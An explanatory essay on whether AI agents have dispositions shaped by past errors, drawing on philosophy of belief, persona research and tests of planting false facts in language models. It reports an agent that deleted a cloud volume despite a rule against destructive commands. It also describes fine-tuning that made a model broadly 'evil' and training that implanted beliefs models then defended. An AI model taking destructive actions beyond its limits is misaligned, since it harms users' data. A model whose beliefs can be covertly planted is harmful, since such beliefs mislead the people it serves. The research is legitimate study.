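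Some developers rely on this view. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document published in January 2026 that describes the character it wants them to have. The company says the document's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. It also believes that narrow training can teach a model something broader than intended. In its example, if developers teach Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, Claude might generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. Similarly, an agent that developers punish for losing a database could learn to avoid blame.

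In the document, Anthropic also hopes that Claude will care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and "try to learn and grow in response", as an ethically mature adult would. Anthropic doesn't want this to involve excessive anxiety or perfectionism, partly because it thinks fear distorts judgement. It also hopes that Claude can find flaws in itself without concluding that its commitment to ethics was never real.

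This is a developer's aim, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not match the document. The passage also leaves open how Claude would learn, since Anthropic notes elsewhere in the document that Claude can lack persistent memory.

### Habits and skills

If training can give a model a disposition, the next question is what kind. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish object-centred dispositions, such as fragility, from the agent-centred abilities that creatures acquire through practice. A glass is fragile because of what it is made of and does nothing to become so, whereas an animal or person acquires an ability by trying something, getting feedback and adjusting.

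Following Ryle, they divide these abilities into habits and skills, and Ryle also called skills intelligent capacities. A habit, such as reciting the alphabet, produces much the same behaviour each time and in a fairly narrow range of conditions. Mountaineering is a skill, because a good climber has to adapt to rock and weather she hasn't met before. Ryle thought a habitual performance is a replica of earlier ones, whereas someone exercising a skill is still learning from each performance. The database administrator has a habit if she always runs the same backup command, and a skill if she can also work out what to do when that command would overwrite the only good copy.

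Kasirzadeh and McGeer conclude that older programs that apply rules written by a programmer have only object-centred dispositions. Such a chess program can lose to the same strategy again and again without developing a reply. They conclude that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, have agent-centred abilities. The simpler abilities are more like habits, and the more advanced ones are more like skills.

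They call these abilities "blended" because they don't quite match the human kinds. A pianist who stops practising gets worse, but a trained system keeps its ability without practice, and engineers can copy the whole ability to another machine. But a simple system that is very reliable in familiar conditions may fail after a small change that wouldn't trouble a person. They leave open whether advanced systems could respond to reasons, though they think responsiveness to reasons is plausibly a matter of degree.

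Their account supports the positive view because it treats changing in response to feedback as the mark of a real ability. It is harder to apply to a deployed language model, which acquired its tendencies through feedback but now has fixed weights. Across separate sessions, the model resembles the chess program that keeps losing. Ryle's remark that the agent is still learning may be true only of the model together with its notes and the people who retrain it.

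The argument is also about learning from rewards. One of its examples of an advanced system is a text generator from 2019 that learned by predicting words. Developers now commonly add training with rewards, so the argument fits current chatbots better than it fits that example.

### Belief judged by behaviour

A lesson is a claim, so we can also ask whether an AI system could believe it. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how someone acts, how they would act, and what they consciously experience. The underlying machinery matters only because it supports these patterns. He compares belief to extraversion. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but any being with the same tendencies would be just as extraverted, whatever was inside it.

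Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as one of the surface features that make up belief, so an AI system without it could not fully believe anything. He expects people to disagree about AI consciousness for a long time and to need a way of talking about these systems in the meantime. He introduces "belief*", which requires the behavioural side of belief but not the experience. A language model believes* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, often mentions it where it is relevant, and rarely denies it or says it doesn't know. The model should also draw the obvious consequences when they matter, and the pattern should be fairly stable unless there is new evidence.

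These conditions have to cover more than conversation to exclude systems like Ryle's chess player. An agent's commands are also text it produces, and a command that ignores the lesson should count against the belief*. Schwitzgebel applies the wider standard to robots. A nursing robot that knows where the pills are will go straight to the right drawer, and if someone has moved them, it will ask about them or search.

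In March 2025, he judged that models did not generally meet his conditions, except for common knowledge such as that Paris is the capital of France. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave inconsistent answers about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. He said the situation was changing fast, and developers have since released much stronger models. His conditions can still be applied to current systems, but these failures are weak evidence about whether those systems meet them.

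An agent's dispositions still don't settle whether an error taught it anything. On Schwitzgebel's view, a believer's history generally doesn't matter, so an agent that had always made backups could believe* the lesson as firmly as one that began making them after losing a database. For Dretske, however, the history of learning gives a state its content.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations on all the theories of representation they consider. In the published version of their paper, they call the data on whether models have robust dispositions to act inconclusive and the question "genuinely open". Coding agents are the best evidence in favour, since they can break a large task into parts, test their work and revise a plan that fails. However, users set the agents' goals, and Millière's argument gives some reason to think that the agents'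 tendencies are shallow. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem may be instability, because a small change in the wording of a request can lead to very different behaviour.

They suggest two replies to the problem of instability, but neither does much to show that AI systems can have dispositions shaped by past errors. One is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that made the mistake would cease to exist when the session ended, and its successor would have to learn the lesson second-hand. The other is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different behaviour in different settings. A model with that goal would follow the lesson only when doing so pleased the user.

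They also count it against current agents that each session starts from a blank slate, which isn't true of agents with saved notes.

### Wellbeing and moral status

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) is mainly about such agents. It discusses some that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town. Each agent's software stored its goals and observations as sentences and used a language model to turn them into plans. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

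What Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call narrow dispositionalism implies that this agent wanted to hold a party. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Neither definition mentions consciousness or biology. Many philosophers also hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Together, the two theories imply that some AI systems already have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved this, but they think uncertainty about it is reason enough to reconsider how people treat such systems.

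Having a desire takes a whole pattern of dispositions, so a tendency to make backups is not enough for wellbeing. Chris Heathwood also argues that a desire contributes to wellbeing only if the agent is genuinely attracted to what it desires, rather than merely disposed to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an interpretation on which acting from rote habit involves no attraction, because the agent didn't reason from a goal to the action. So if losing the database left the agent only with a habit of making backups, its wellbeing would be unaffected. If the agent now pursued the safety of its users' data as a goal, losing that data might be bad for the agent too.

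Anyone who thinks that belief and desire involve dispositions to have conscious experiences will reject this argument. On the hedonic theory of desire, for example, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without taking any pleasure in it. They add that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious.

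These replies work better against the hedonic theory than against Schwitzgebel. A person who acts from duty without pleasure may still have other conscious experiences, and Schwitzgebel could say that we would know only that the aliens had beliefs*. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they know of no argument from him that including experience improves the theory, but *Superficialism About Belief* contains one. It argues that we ascribe beliefs partly because we care what people think and feel. If someone called a garment hideous and refused to wear it, but felt only delight whenever she saw it, we would hesitate to say that she believed it was hideous.

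This is a good reason to be careful about crediting AI systems with beliefs, and therefore with wellbeing, but it doesn't count against their having dispositions shaped by lessons, since those require no experience.

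## The view that there is no sharp line between the two

Some older philosophical arguments cast doubt on the assumption, shared by sceptics and their opponents, that representing a lesson is separate from having dispositions shaped by it. If even reciting a lesson takes a tendency to respond in certain ways, then an agent that "only represents" the lesson already has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others, so the two options are not mutually exclusive.

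### Ryle's regress and Carroll's tortoise

Ryle argued that some knowledge must consist in a readiness to act without first consulting a rule. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they have to pick one that suits the case and apply it sensibly. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, they would need a second rule for using the first, a third for using the second, and so on, and could never start.

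Lewis Carroll had made a similar point about logic in 1895, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts it and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Months later, Achilles is still adding premises. Ryle took the story to show that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, not having one more piece of information.

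The PocketOS agent had a rule against destructive git commands but deleted a cloud volume. Its developers could add a rule that the first one covers cloud volumes and, after the next accident, another that it covers backups. These additions may well help, because each names a new case. But they would not help an agent that never held back after concluding that a rule covered what it was about to do. That step has to come from how the agent responds to rules, not from another instruction.

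Intellectualists reply that using knowledge doesn't require consulting it. In Carl Ginet's example, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, using her knowledge that this opens the door without putting it to herself in words. If they are right, the regress never starts. But their reply also grants the point that matters for the database agent, because a person who knows something in this way is disposed to use it.

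The regress shows that a rule guides conduct only through dispositions, but an agent can have a rule without being disposed to follow it, as the tortoise does. The case against a sharp line therefore also depends on the claim that representing requires dispositions. Yetman's conditions for representation include an effect on behaviour, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find that theories of representation in general have converged on a similar requirement. By this standard, a state that carried information about backups but didn't affect anything the agent said or did would not represent backups. Even an agent that merely recites the lesson is disposed to answer certain questions in a certain way.

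### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The same issue arises over whether an agent that recites a lesson and then ignores it believes the lesson. Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that believing something means having dispositions that match, closely enough, the cluster people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and infer that there is beer in the house. These dispositions are behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive, and no single one is necessary or sufficient. His superficialism and his "belief*" for machines develop the same idea. Schwitzgebel finds a forerunner in Ryle, who wrote that believing the ice is thin means telling people so and also being "prone to skate warily".

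People often match only part of the cluster. In Schwitzgebel's example, Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses words like *anarquista* as masculine when talking about a man. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing the generalisation and failing to believe it. She is quite confident both when she states the rule and when she breaks it, so her state differs from being unsure, as she might be about an election.

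An agent that recites the lesson, criticises a colleague's script for ignoring it and then deletes the only copy of a database is also an in-between case. But not every lapse counts against an agent having the disposition. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but denies it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy, he believes it no less. Schwitzgebel thinks no rule can separate such excusable lapses from real departures, but that it matters in how many circumstances the pattern is likely to fail and how important those circumstances are. An agent that makes no copy because it lacks permission to write to another disk has a much better excuse than one that skips the copy whenever a user sounds impatient, since impatient users are common.

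### Belief as a stored representation

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend the main alternative. They hold that to believe something is to have a certain relation to a mental representation, which the mind stores in the same literal sense as a computer stores data. Storage is separate from access, so a person may find a stored representation easy or hard to retrieve, and it may be available for speech but not for other tasks. They also think minds store beliefs in separate fragments, which lets a person hold contradictory beliefs. David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel.

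On this account, the agent that recites the lesson and deletes anyway may fully believe it. It retrieves the lesson when someone asks about good practice but fails to retrieve it halfway through a list of commands. It may also have stored a contradictory belief, for example, that test data never need a copy, and retrieve that one while it works.

The two accounts also differ on an agent whose developers penalised careless deletions without stating the rule. It reliably makes copies but can't say why. Schwitzgebel describes a driver who knows when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but can't put this into words. He would probably treat the agent the same way, as matching the behavioural part of the pattern and little of the verbal part. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the answer depends on whether training left a representation of the rule inside the network, and the agent's copying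 doesn't settle that.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that only their view explains why believers behave as they do. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to act likewise needs some mental event to trigger it, such as the activation of a representation. They also cite a card-sorting experiment. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the piles were the same. Similarly, "copy before deleting" and "never delete what you haven't copied" require the same conduct, but an agent might follow one better than the other. A list of the agent's dispositions would include this difference but not explain it.

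Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, replies that this is like insisting that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". Something inside people explains their extraversion, but it needn't be one item per trait. As a partial compromise, he allows that a matching representation might be present whenever someone believes something, though belief doesn't consist in it. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* Schwitzgebel (2023) adds that it is hard to say which of many nearly redundant representations a person has stored. The database agent might have stored one rule about deleting anything, or separate rules about databases and cloud volumes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider this an empirical question, because retrieving a stored belief should usually be quicker than working one out. Someone who has stored the belief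 that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127.

Representationalism has a more serious problem as a guide to the agent's conduct. Mandelbaum holds, as Schwitzgebel reports, that anyone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after rejecting it, because the mind stores the representation and it starts to influence thought. If belief required so little in an AI system too, the agent would believe every rule in its instructions as soon as it read it, and its customers would learn almost nothing from knowing that it believed the lesson. Philosophers who look for beliefs inside language models usually require more than a stored representation. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose conditions Millière and Buckner set out, require a belief-like state to track the truth, fit with the model's other such states and work across subjects.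 They also require it to help guide what the model produces, which brings dispositions back into the definition of belief.

Neural networks give another reason to think the two theories are closer than they look. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are mostly inactive, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he says, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. But the weights determine which activations follow from which inputs, and contain no sentence about backups that the model could look up. A lesson in the weights is therefore largely a disposition to produce certain activations when certain text arrives. This makes stored content hard to distinguish from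 disposition in the weights, although the distinction remains clear for a lesson in a file the agent hasn't opened.

### Differences of degree

The question is partly verbal. One philosopher says that the agent is in between believing the lesson and not believing it, and another says that it believes the lesson but fails to retrieve it. The data are gone either way. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. We could know everything about her and still have no answer to what she "really" believes. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether an agent has really learned its lesson.

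Even without a sharp line, agents can differ greatly in how far a lesson shapes what they do. Suppose two agents both state perfectly the lesson that data should be copied before it is deleted, but in 100 varied deletion jobs one makes a copy 95 times and the other 10 times. Both may fall somewhere between having the disposition and only representing the lesson, but a company would be foolish to treat them alike. It would also want to know where each agent fails, because five random failures are different from a failure on every cloud volume. A disposition to state the lesson may be enough for an agent that writes training manuals, but not for one with access to a live database.

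Gradual learning makes testing harder. Schwitzgebel notes that psychologists disagree about the age at which children know that objects still exist when out of sight, and that researchers tend to trust the methods that give the age they favour. He argues that if such knowledge builds up slowly, equally good methods should give different ages. Two sound tests of an agent could likewise give different results. He also warns that questionnaires about values record what people say rather than how they generally act, which is a good reason not to rely on asking an agent whether it has learned.

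Even if there is no sharp line, it must still be true that a different lesson would have produced a different tendency. This requirement applies on either theory of belief. A tendency can depend on a lesson only in part, since the lesson might explain why the agent copies databases but not why it copies folders. Even partial dependence is a fact about what caused the tendency, and it holds whatever we call the agent's state of mind.

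### Whose disposition it is

So far "the agent" has meant a single thing with a single set of dispositions. That is doubtful for a language model, because one set of weights serves many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which of the entities associated with a model, if any, has the mental states people ascribe to it. The same question arises for dispositions, even if none of these entities has a mind.

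Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the network, because a model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently in different settings to have one character. Goldstein and Lederman also think that ascribing beliefs and desires to the model predicts its behaviour badly, so they ascribe them to single instances. In *Claude's Right to Die?* (2025), they warn that when Anthropic lets Claude end distressing chats, the result could be akin to unintended suicide. That worry makes much more sense if the subject exists only in one chat, since the network keeps running elsewhere.

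A "virtual instance" is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Successive replies may come from computers in different places, and a single computer may handle many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, compares this to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even though hardware around the world implements it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers links the "quasi-agents" people talk with to conversation-based threads of memory. A thread can continue even when the software switches models partway through.

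Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch ends one potential mind and starts another. As a model processes text, it keeps internal records that later steps draw on. A different model can't use these records, so it has to read the transcript and build its own. The records can include plans. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found a feature for "rabbit" active before the line had begun. Suppose the database agent has apologised for a deletion and plans to copy the next volume, but hasn't written the plan down. If the software now switches models, the new model can read the apology and state the lesson just as well, but the plan is lost unless the new model forms it again. On the thread view, one subject has kept its lesson and lost a plan, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's view, a new subject has got the lesson from the transcript.

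Jonathan Birch denies that anything in a conversation persists in the relevant way, because he sees only a transcript and similar weights connecting each step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that by the 101st token, a model such as Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. That number alone is weak evidence about minds. The "rabbit" feature is better evidence because it shows that a link can carry a plan that isn't yet in the transcript.

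The remaining candidate is the persona, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable profile of dispositions that people can recognise again and interpret as a character. Their evidence includes an experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan, who fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes files. The model became broadly "evil", and when asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. Other researchers traced such changes to persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and could induce or suppress the misbehaviour by adding or subtracting activity along these directions. Since training on one kind of deletion changed the model's character, a lesson about deletion might also take effect through the persona, although Dunefsky and Cohan's experiment didn't test that.

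Suppose the ordinary assistant persona is careful with data, and a long conversation pushes the model into a reckless persona without changing the network's weights. The earlier text and internal records are still available, so the reckless persona can recite the lesson, but it may no longer be disposed to follow it. If the disposition belongs to the virtual instance, one subject has changed character, as the railway worker Phineas Gage did after an iron rod went through his brain. If it belongs to the persona within that conversation, a different subject has taken over, with access to its predecessor's memories but without its caution. Beckmann and Butlin also consider a view on which the assistant persona is one mind across all the conversations in which it appears. On that view, the mind would still have the lesson.

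Playing a part is usually shallower than this. In work that Beckmann and Butlin cite, the assistant persona refuses harmful requests even while it plays Voldemort, but a model pushed deeply into the character does not. Beckmann and Butlin take both persona views seriously but don't claim that either is correct. Both views need personas to be fairly distinct and stable, and the evidence for this is preliminary. The main study that mapped the space of personas used 275 prompted roles in three open models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) also points out that a persona vector is a direction researchers construct from a contrast they have chosen. Finding one for carelessness would not prove that a separate careless persona exists.

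Which bearer of a disposition matters depends on what someone wants to know. A company that runs thousands of short sessions cares mainly about how the network behaves as the assistant at the start of each session. An agent that has just apologised may be more careful for the rest of that conversation, and tests in fresh sessions would not detect this. They would also not detect the reckless persona, which might appear only after a long conversation with a persistent user.

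## Behavioural tests that could tell the two apart

Brain damage can erase a person's memory of an experience but leave the reaction they learned from it, or erase the reaction but leave the memory. The best-known case is a woman with profound amnesia whom the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède examined early in the twentieth century. He pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand as they shook hands. According to *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, she refused to take his hand the next day but couldn't recall why.

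According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on learning without awareness, the woman defended her refusal by claiming it was well known that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. So she had lost the episode but could state something close to the lesson. She may have felt reluctant first and then looked for a plausible reason. Either way, the case separates being disposed to avoid an error from remembering it, but not from being able to state the lesson. It is also an anecdote about one patient, and *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* only presumes that she had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events.

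In *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995) studied three patients with brain damage. They paired certain sights or sounds with a stimulus that provokes an involuntary bodily reaction. Healthy people normally begin to react to the sight or sound alone, and can say which ones came with the stimulus. A patient with damage to the amygdala, a region important for emotional learning, learned which ones came with the stimulus but did not develop the reaction. The reverse was true of a patient with damage to the hippocampus. The patient with damage to both regions learned neither.

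An involuntary reaction is very different from following a lesson. But *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, cites evidence that people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of experiences and make decisions based on it. Researchers still dispute whether conditioning can happen without awareness. According to *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning*, some researchers hold that a single mechanism drives conditioning. On a strong version of their view, nobody can show the reaction without being able to state the association. The hippocampal patient is evidence against the strong version, but only a single case.

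### Why a double dissociation is stronger evidence

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another, and a double dissociation when different damage in another person has the reverse effect.

A single dissociation is easy to over-interpret. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, a paper on magnetic brain stimulation experiments, warns that one task may simply be less sensitive than the other, or one process harder to measure. The same problem arises if the database agent always states the lesson but rarely follows it. Stating and following could both depend on one quantity rather than two separate ones. Call it p, how thoroughly the agent has absorbed the lesson on a scale from 0 to 1. If stating the lesson takes a p of 0.2 and acting on it takes 0.7, an agent at 0.5 will state it but not act on it until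 more of the same training raises p to 0.7.

Now add a second agent that makes copies reliably but can't state the rule. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof, which it credits to Schmidt and Biafora, that no single p can explain both agents. Let C be how often an agent states the lesson and D how often it acts on it, and suppose that both depend only on p and that neither ever falls as p rises:

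C = f(p), D = g(p)

The first agent states the lesson more often than the second but acts on it less often. A single factor that raises both rates can't explain this, because the first agent would need both more and less of it than the second. The agents must therefore differ in at least two ways.

Language model researchers often report a knowing-doing gap, the difference between how often a model states the right course and how often it then takes it. This is a single dissociation, and it would be much stronger evidence alongside the opposite case, such as an agent that learned from penalties to make copies but does not know why it makes them.

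Even a double dissociation doesn't show that a system has two separate parts. As *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it, neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred that two brain areas are relatively independent because some patients can't produce speech but understand it, while others have the reverse problem. Critics object that this assumes the mind is built from modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can emerge in connectionist networks, which have no such modules. Language models are networks of this broad kind, so a double dissociation in one would be poor evidence that it keeps lessons in one place and habits in another.

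### Seven tests

Testing an AI system on the same lesson in several ways is like both questioning a patient and measuring her reaction. An agent could pass any one of the following seven tests for the wrong reason.

The easiest test to run is recall. In a fresh session, a tester asks the agent what it should do before deleting data. If it answers correctly and later destroys the only copy of something, the tester can rule out ignorance of the lesson as the cause. The answer doesn't show how the agent works when nobody is asking. Testers should keep recall questions out of the sessions where they watch the agent work, because the question itself can prompt the agent to make a backup.

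Testing whether an agent uses a lesson unprompted requires a job that shares the lesson's structure but not its words. For example, a small office asks the agent to install new router software, which will wipe settthat exist nowhere else. The request doesn't mention databases, backups or deletion. If the agent exports the settings first, it is not just reacting to familiar words or to a reminder from the tester. Ryle's chess player would fail this test. One success could be luck or a habit specific to routers, so the test needs many different jobs of this kind.

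If the lesson is stored in a written note, the tester can remove the note and repeat the jobs. If the agent still makes copies, something other than the note is sustaining the behaviour, probably the weights. If it stops, the disposition belonged to the model and the note together, so the agent would lose it whenever the software dropped the note.

A matched control tests whether any note or extra training would have made the agent more careful. The tester compares the agent with a second one that is identical except that it lacks the lesson or the record of the error. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with agents' written notes. If the lesson is a note, the second agent should get a note of the same length and tone, taken from an equally long conversation. If one agent had a detailed accident report and the other had nothing, the tester would attribute to the lesson any effect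 that a long, serious document has on its own.

The control can't show which part of the lesson matters, so the tester also needs a reversed lesson. One version of the report might say that the company lost its data because nobody made a copy. The other might say that a forgotten copy leaked, and that the agent should never make one before deleting. If the agent makes more copies after the first version and fewer after the second, the lesson's content is responsible. If both versions lead to more copying, the agent is probably responding to the topic or to the mention of an accident. This directly tests whether a different lesson would have produced a different tendency. It works badly for very familiar lessons, because the agent may have good reason to ignore the reversed version. A fairer test uses a lesson whose two versions are about equally plausible, such as which of a company's two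 storage volumes corrupts its snapshots.

In most tests, making a backup takes no effort, and an agent might make copies only when that is true. So the tester makes backing up inconvenient. For example, the copy takes an hour, or the user writes for the third time that she is late for a meeting. Increasing the inconvenience in steps and recording where the agent stops copying is more informative than marking a single pass or failure, because the stopping point gives the bounds of the commitment in Fleig-Goldstein's sense. The inconvenience should not outweigh the value of the data, since an agent that declines to spend six hours copying worthless test files hasn't failed the test.

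Finally, the tester needs boundary cases, where the lesson should not apply, such as a customer's request to erase all her data. Boundary cases rule out a blanket habit, and also the general timidity that a scolding might produce. A simple measure is

discrimination = P(copy | lesson applies) − P(copy | lesson does not apply)

One imaginary agent makes a copy in 95 per cent of ordinary deletions and 90 per cent of erasure requests, a discrimination of 5 points. Another makes a copy in 85 per cent and 10 per cent respectively, a discrimination of 75 points. A tester who looked only at ordinary deletions would wrongly pick the first agent.

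### A worked example with invented numbers

A tester can apply the same approach to the lesson that societies confident of their morals have often been badly wrong. The tester could write cases in which a model advises an institution that wants to act on a moral view most people now hold. Each case would offer a reversible option and an irreversible one. For instance, a foundation might write today's view of acceptable animal research into a charter nobody can amend, or adopt it as a policy to be reviewed every ten years. None of the cases would mention slavery or past moral error.

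All the figures here are invented. With no note, the models choose the reversible option in 40 per cent of cases. With a note that states the lesson, they choose it in 70 per cent. It would be natural to report that the lesson raised the rate by 30 points. But the tester also tries a neutral note, a passage of the same length and seriousness about the same historical societies, with no moral drawn, and the rate is 55 per cent. The 30 points then divide in two:

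70 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (70 − 55) = 15 + 15

Having a serious historical passage in view produced half of the change, so the lesson's content can account for only the other 15 points.

Even those 15 points need some care. With 100 cases in each condition, treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.068

so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 points to 28. With 1,000 cases per condition it narrows to between 11 and 19. The answer also depends on the neutral note. A passage about wars might leave the rate at 45 per cent, and a passage about slave-owners might bring the moral to mind without stating it, in which case the tester would be subtracting part of the lesson's own effect.

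It would help to test another note with the opposite lesson, that confident reformers were usually right and delay led to deaths. If the rate falls to 45 per cent, below the neutral note's 55, the models are following the notes' account of the past. If it stays near 70, they have probably learned only to be cautious when a note contains a moral. The tester would also want a boundary case, such as a country writing a permanent ban on slavery into its constitution. This is an irreversible moral choice, but a model that recommends reviewing the ban every ten years has misapplied the lesson.

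### Believe It or Not

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most thorough tests of this kind, though on facts. They tested whether a language model can come to believe a falsehood that researchers plant in it, or only repeats it. Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. They planted 24 falsehoods, usually one at a time. Some were plausible claims about recent events, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

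Researchers compared three ways of planting a fact in a language model. In the first, they asserted the fact in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts that Claude had written. In the second, they edited the model's weights directly to change which object it associates with a subject. In the third, which they call synthetic document finetuning, they trained Llama on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that a language model had written as if the fact were true.

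The tests of generality used tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tasks for that claim were writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and making rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. These tasks resemble the test of unprompted use. Except on the most absurd facts, the prompted models and the models trained on documents did well, and the edited models did badly.

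The researchers then challenged the models by telling them they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, by asking them to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, and by having Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Models abandoned the beliefs that came from prompts but kept most of those that came from document training, and some tried to persuade Claude that the planted fact was true. Beliefs in the absurd facts were again the least robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case.

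The results for the prompted models are the most relevant to lessons, since a written note is also a prompt. These models would have scored highly on a test of unprompted use, and they differed from the trained models only when their beliefs were challenged. The study challenged them with arguments but didn't test time pressure, and an agent is more likely to drop a lesson about backups because the user is in a hurry than because somebody refutes it.

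The researchers also checked whether the trained models might be pretending to believe the false facts. They told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, while the document-trained models usually kept their false beliefs under the same instruction. The false beliefs of a document-trained version of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, also hardly weakened when it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering.

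The remaining measure, internal similarity, gave less clear results. Ordinary probes classed the planted facts as true whether they came from a prompt or from documents. Stricter probes, which the researchers trained on a smaller Llama model to look for any difference at all, picked out most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from document training. The researchers caution that such a difference may not mean disbelief, because a probe might detect some quirk of the synthetic documents.

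In one comparison, the researchers kept the number of training documents fixed and varied how much they differed. Models trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about a fact roughly as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much worse at applying it indirectly. Testing the models only with direct questions would have missed this difference. The result also suggests that training an agent on 40,000 wordings of one accident report would be a poor way to teach it a lesson.

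The study also included something like a boundary case, in which models given the simplest form of document training brought up the planted fact where it didn't belong. One model, trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug to someone who wanted advice on a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages or putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document reduced this, but neither removed it completely.

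Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts and that normative beliefs may behave differently. A model writing a recipe has to give an oven temperature, so it has to draw on what it learned about temperatures. An agent can finish a deletion job without making a backup, so to act on the lesson it has to notice that the lesson applies and put it ahead of finishing quickly. The false facts were also easier to test than most lessons. An ordinary model doesn't recommend 450°F, so if a trained one does, the planted fact is the likely cause. Backing up first is a familiar lesson that an ordinary model may also follow, so the tester has to compare how often the two models act on it.

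### Facts supplied in the prompt

Training a new model for each fact is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried instead to train one model to believe any fact they put in a labelled slot in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot before each document. Then they tested it on facts that were not in its training. Their belief rate counts only responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

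When a user twice told the original model that reliable sources contradicted the fact, the model still asserted the fact at the end of only 0.6 per cent of conversations. The trained model did so in 47 per cent, and in 55 per cent after a further round of training that rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the slot. Models trained on a single fact in the older way did so even more often. So a belief that rests on text in the prompt can survive a challenge, but at present it is more fragile than one in the weights.

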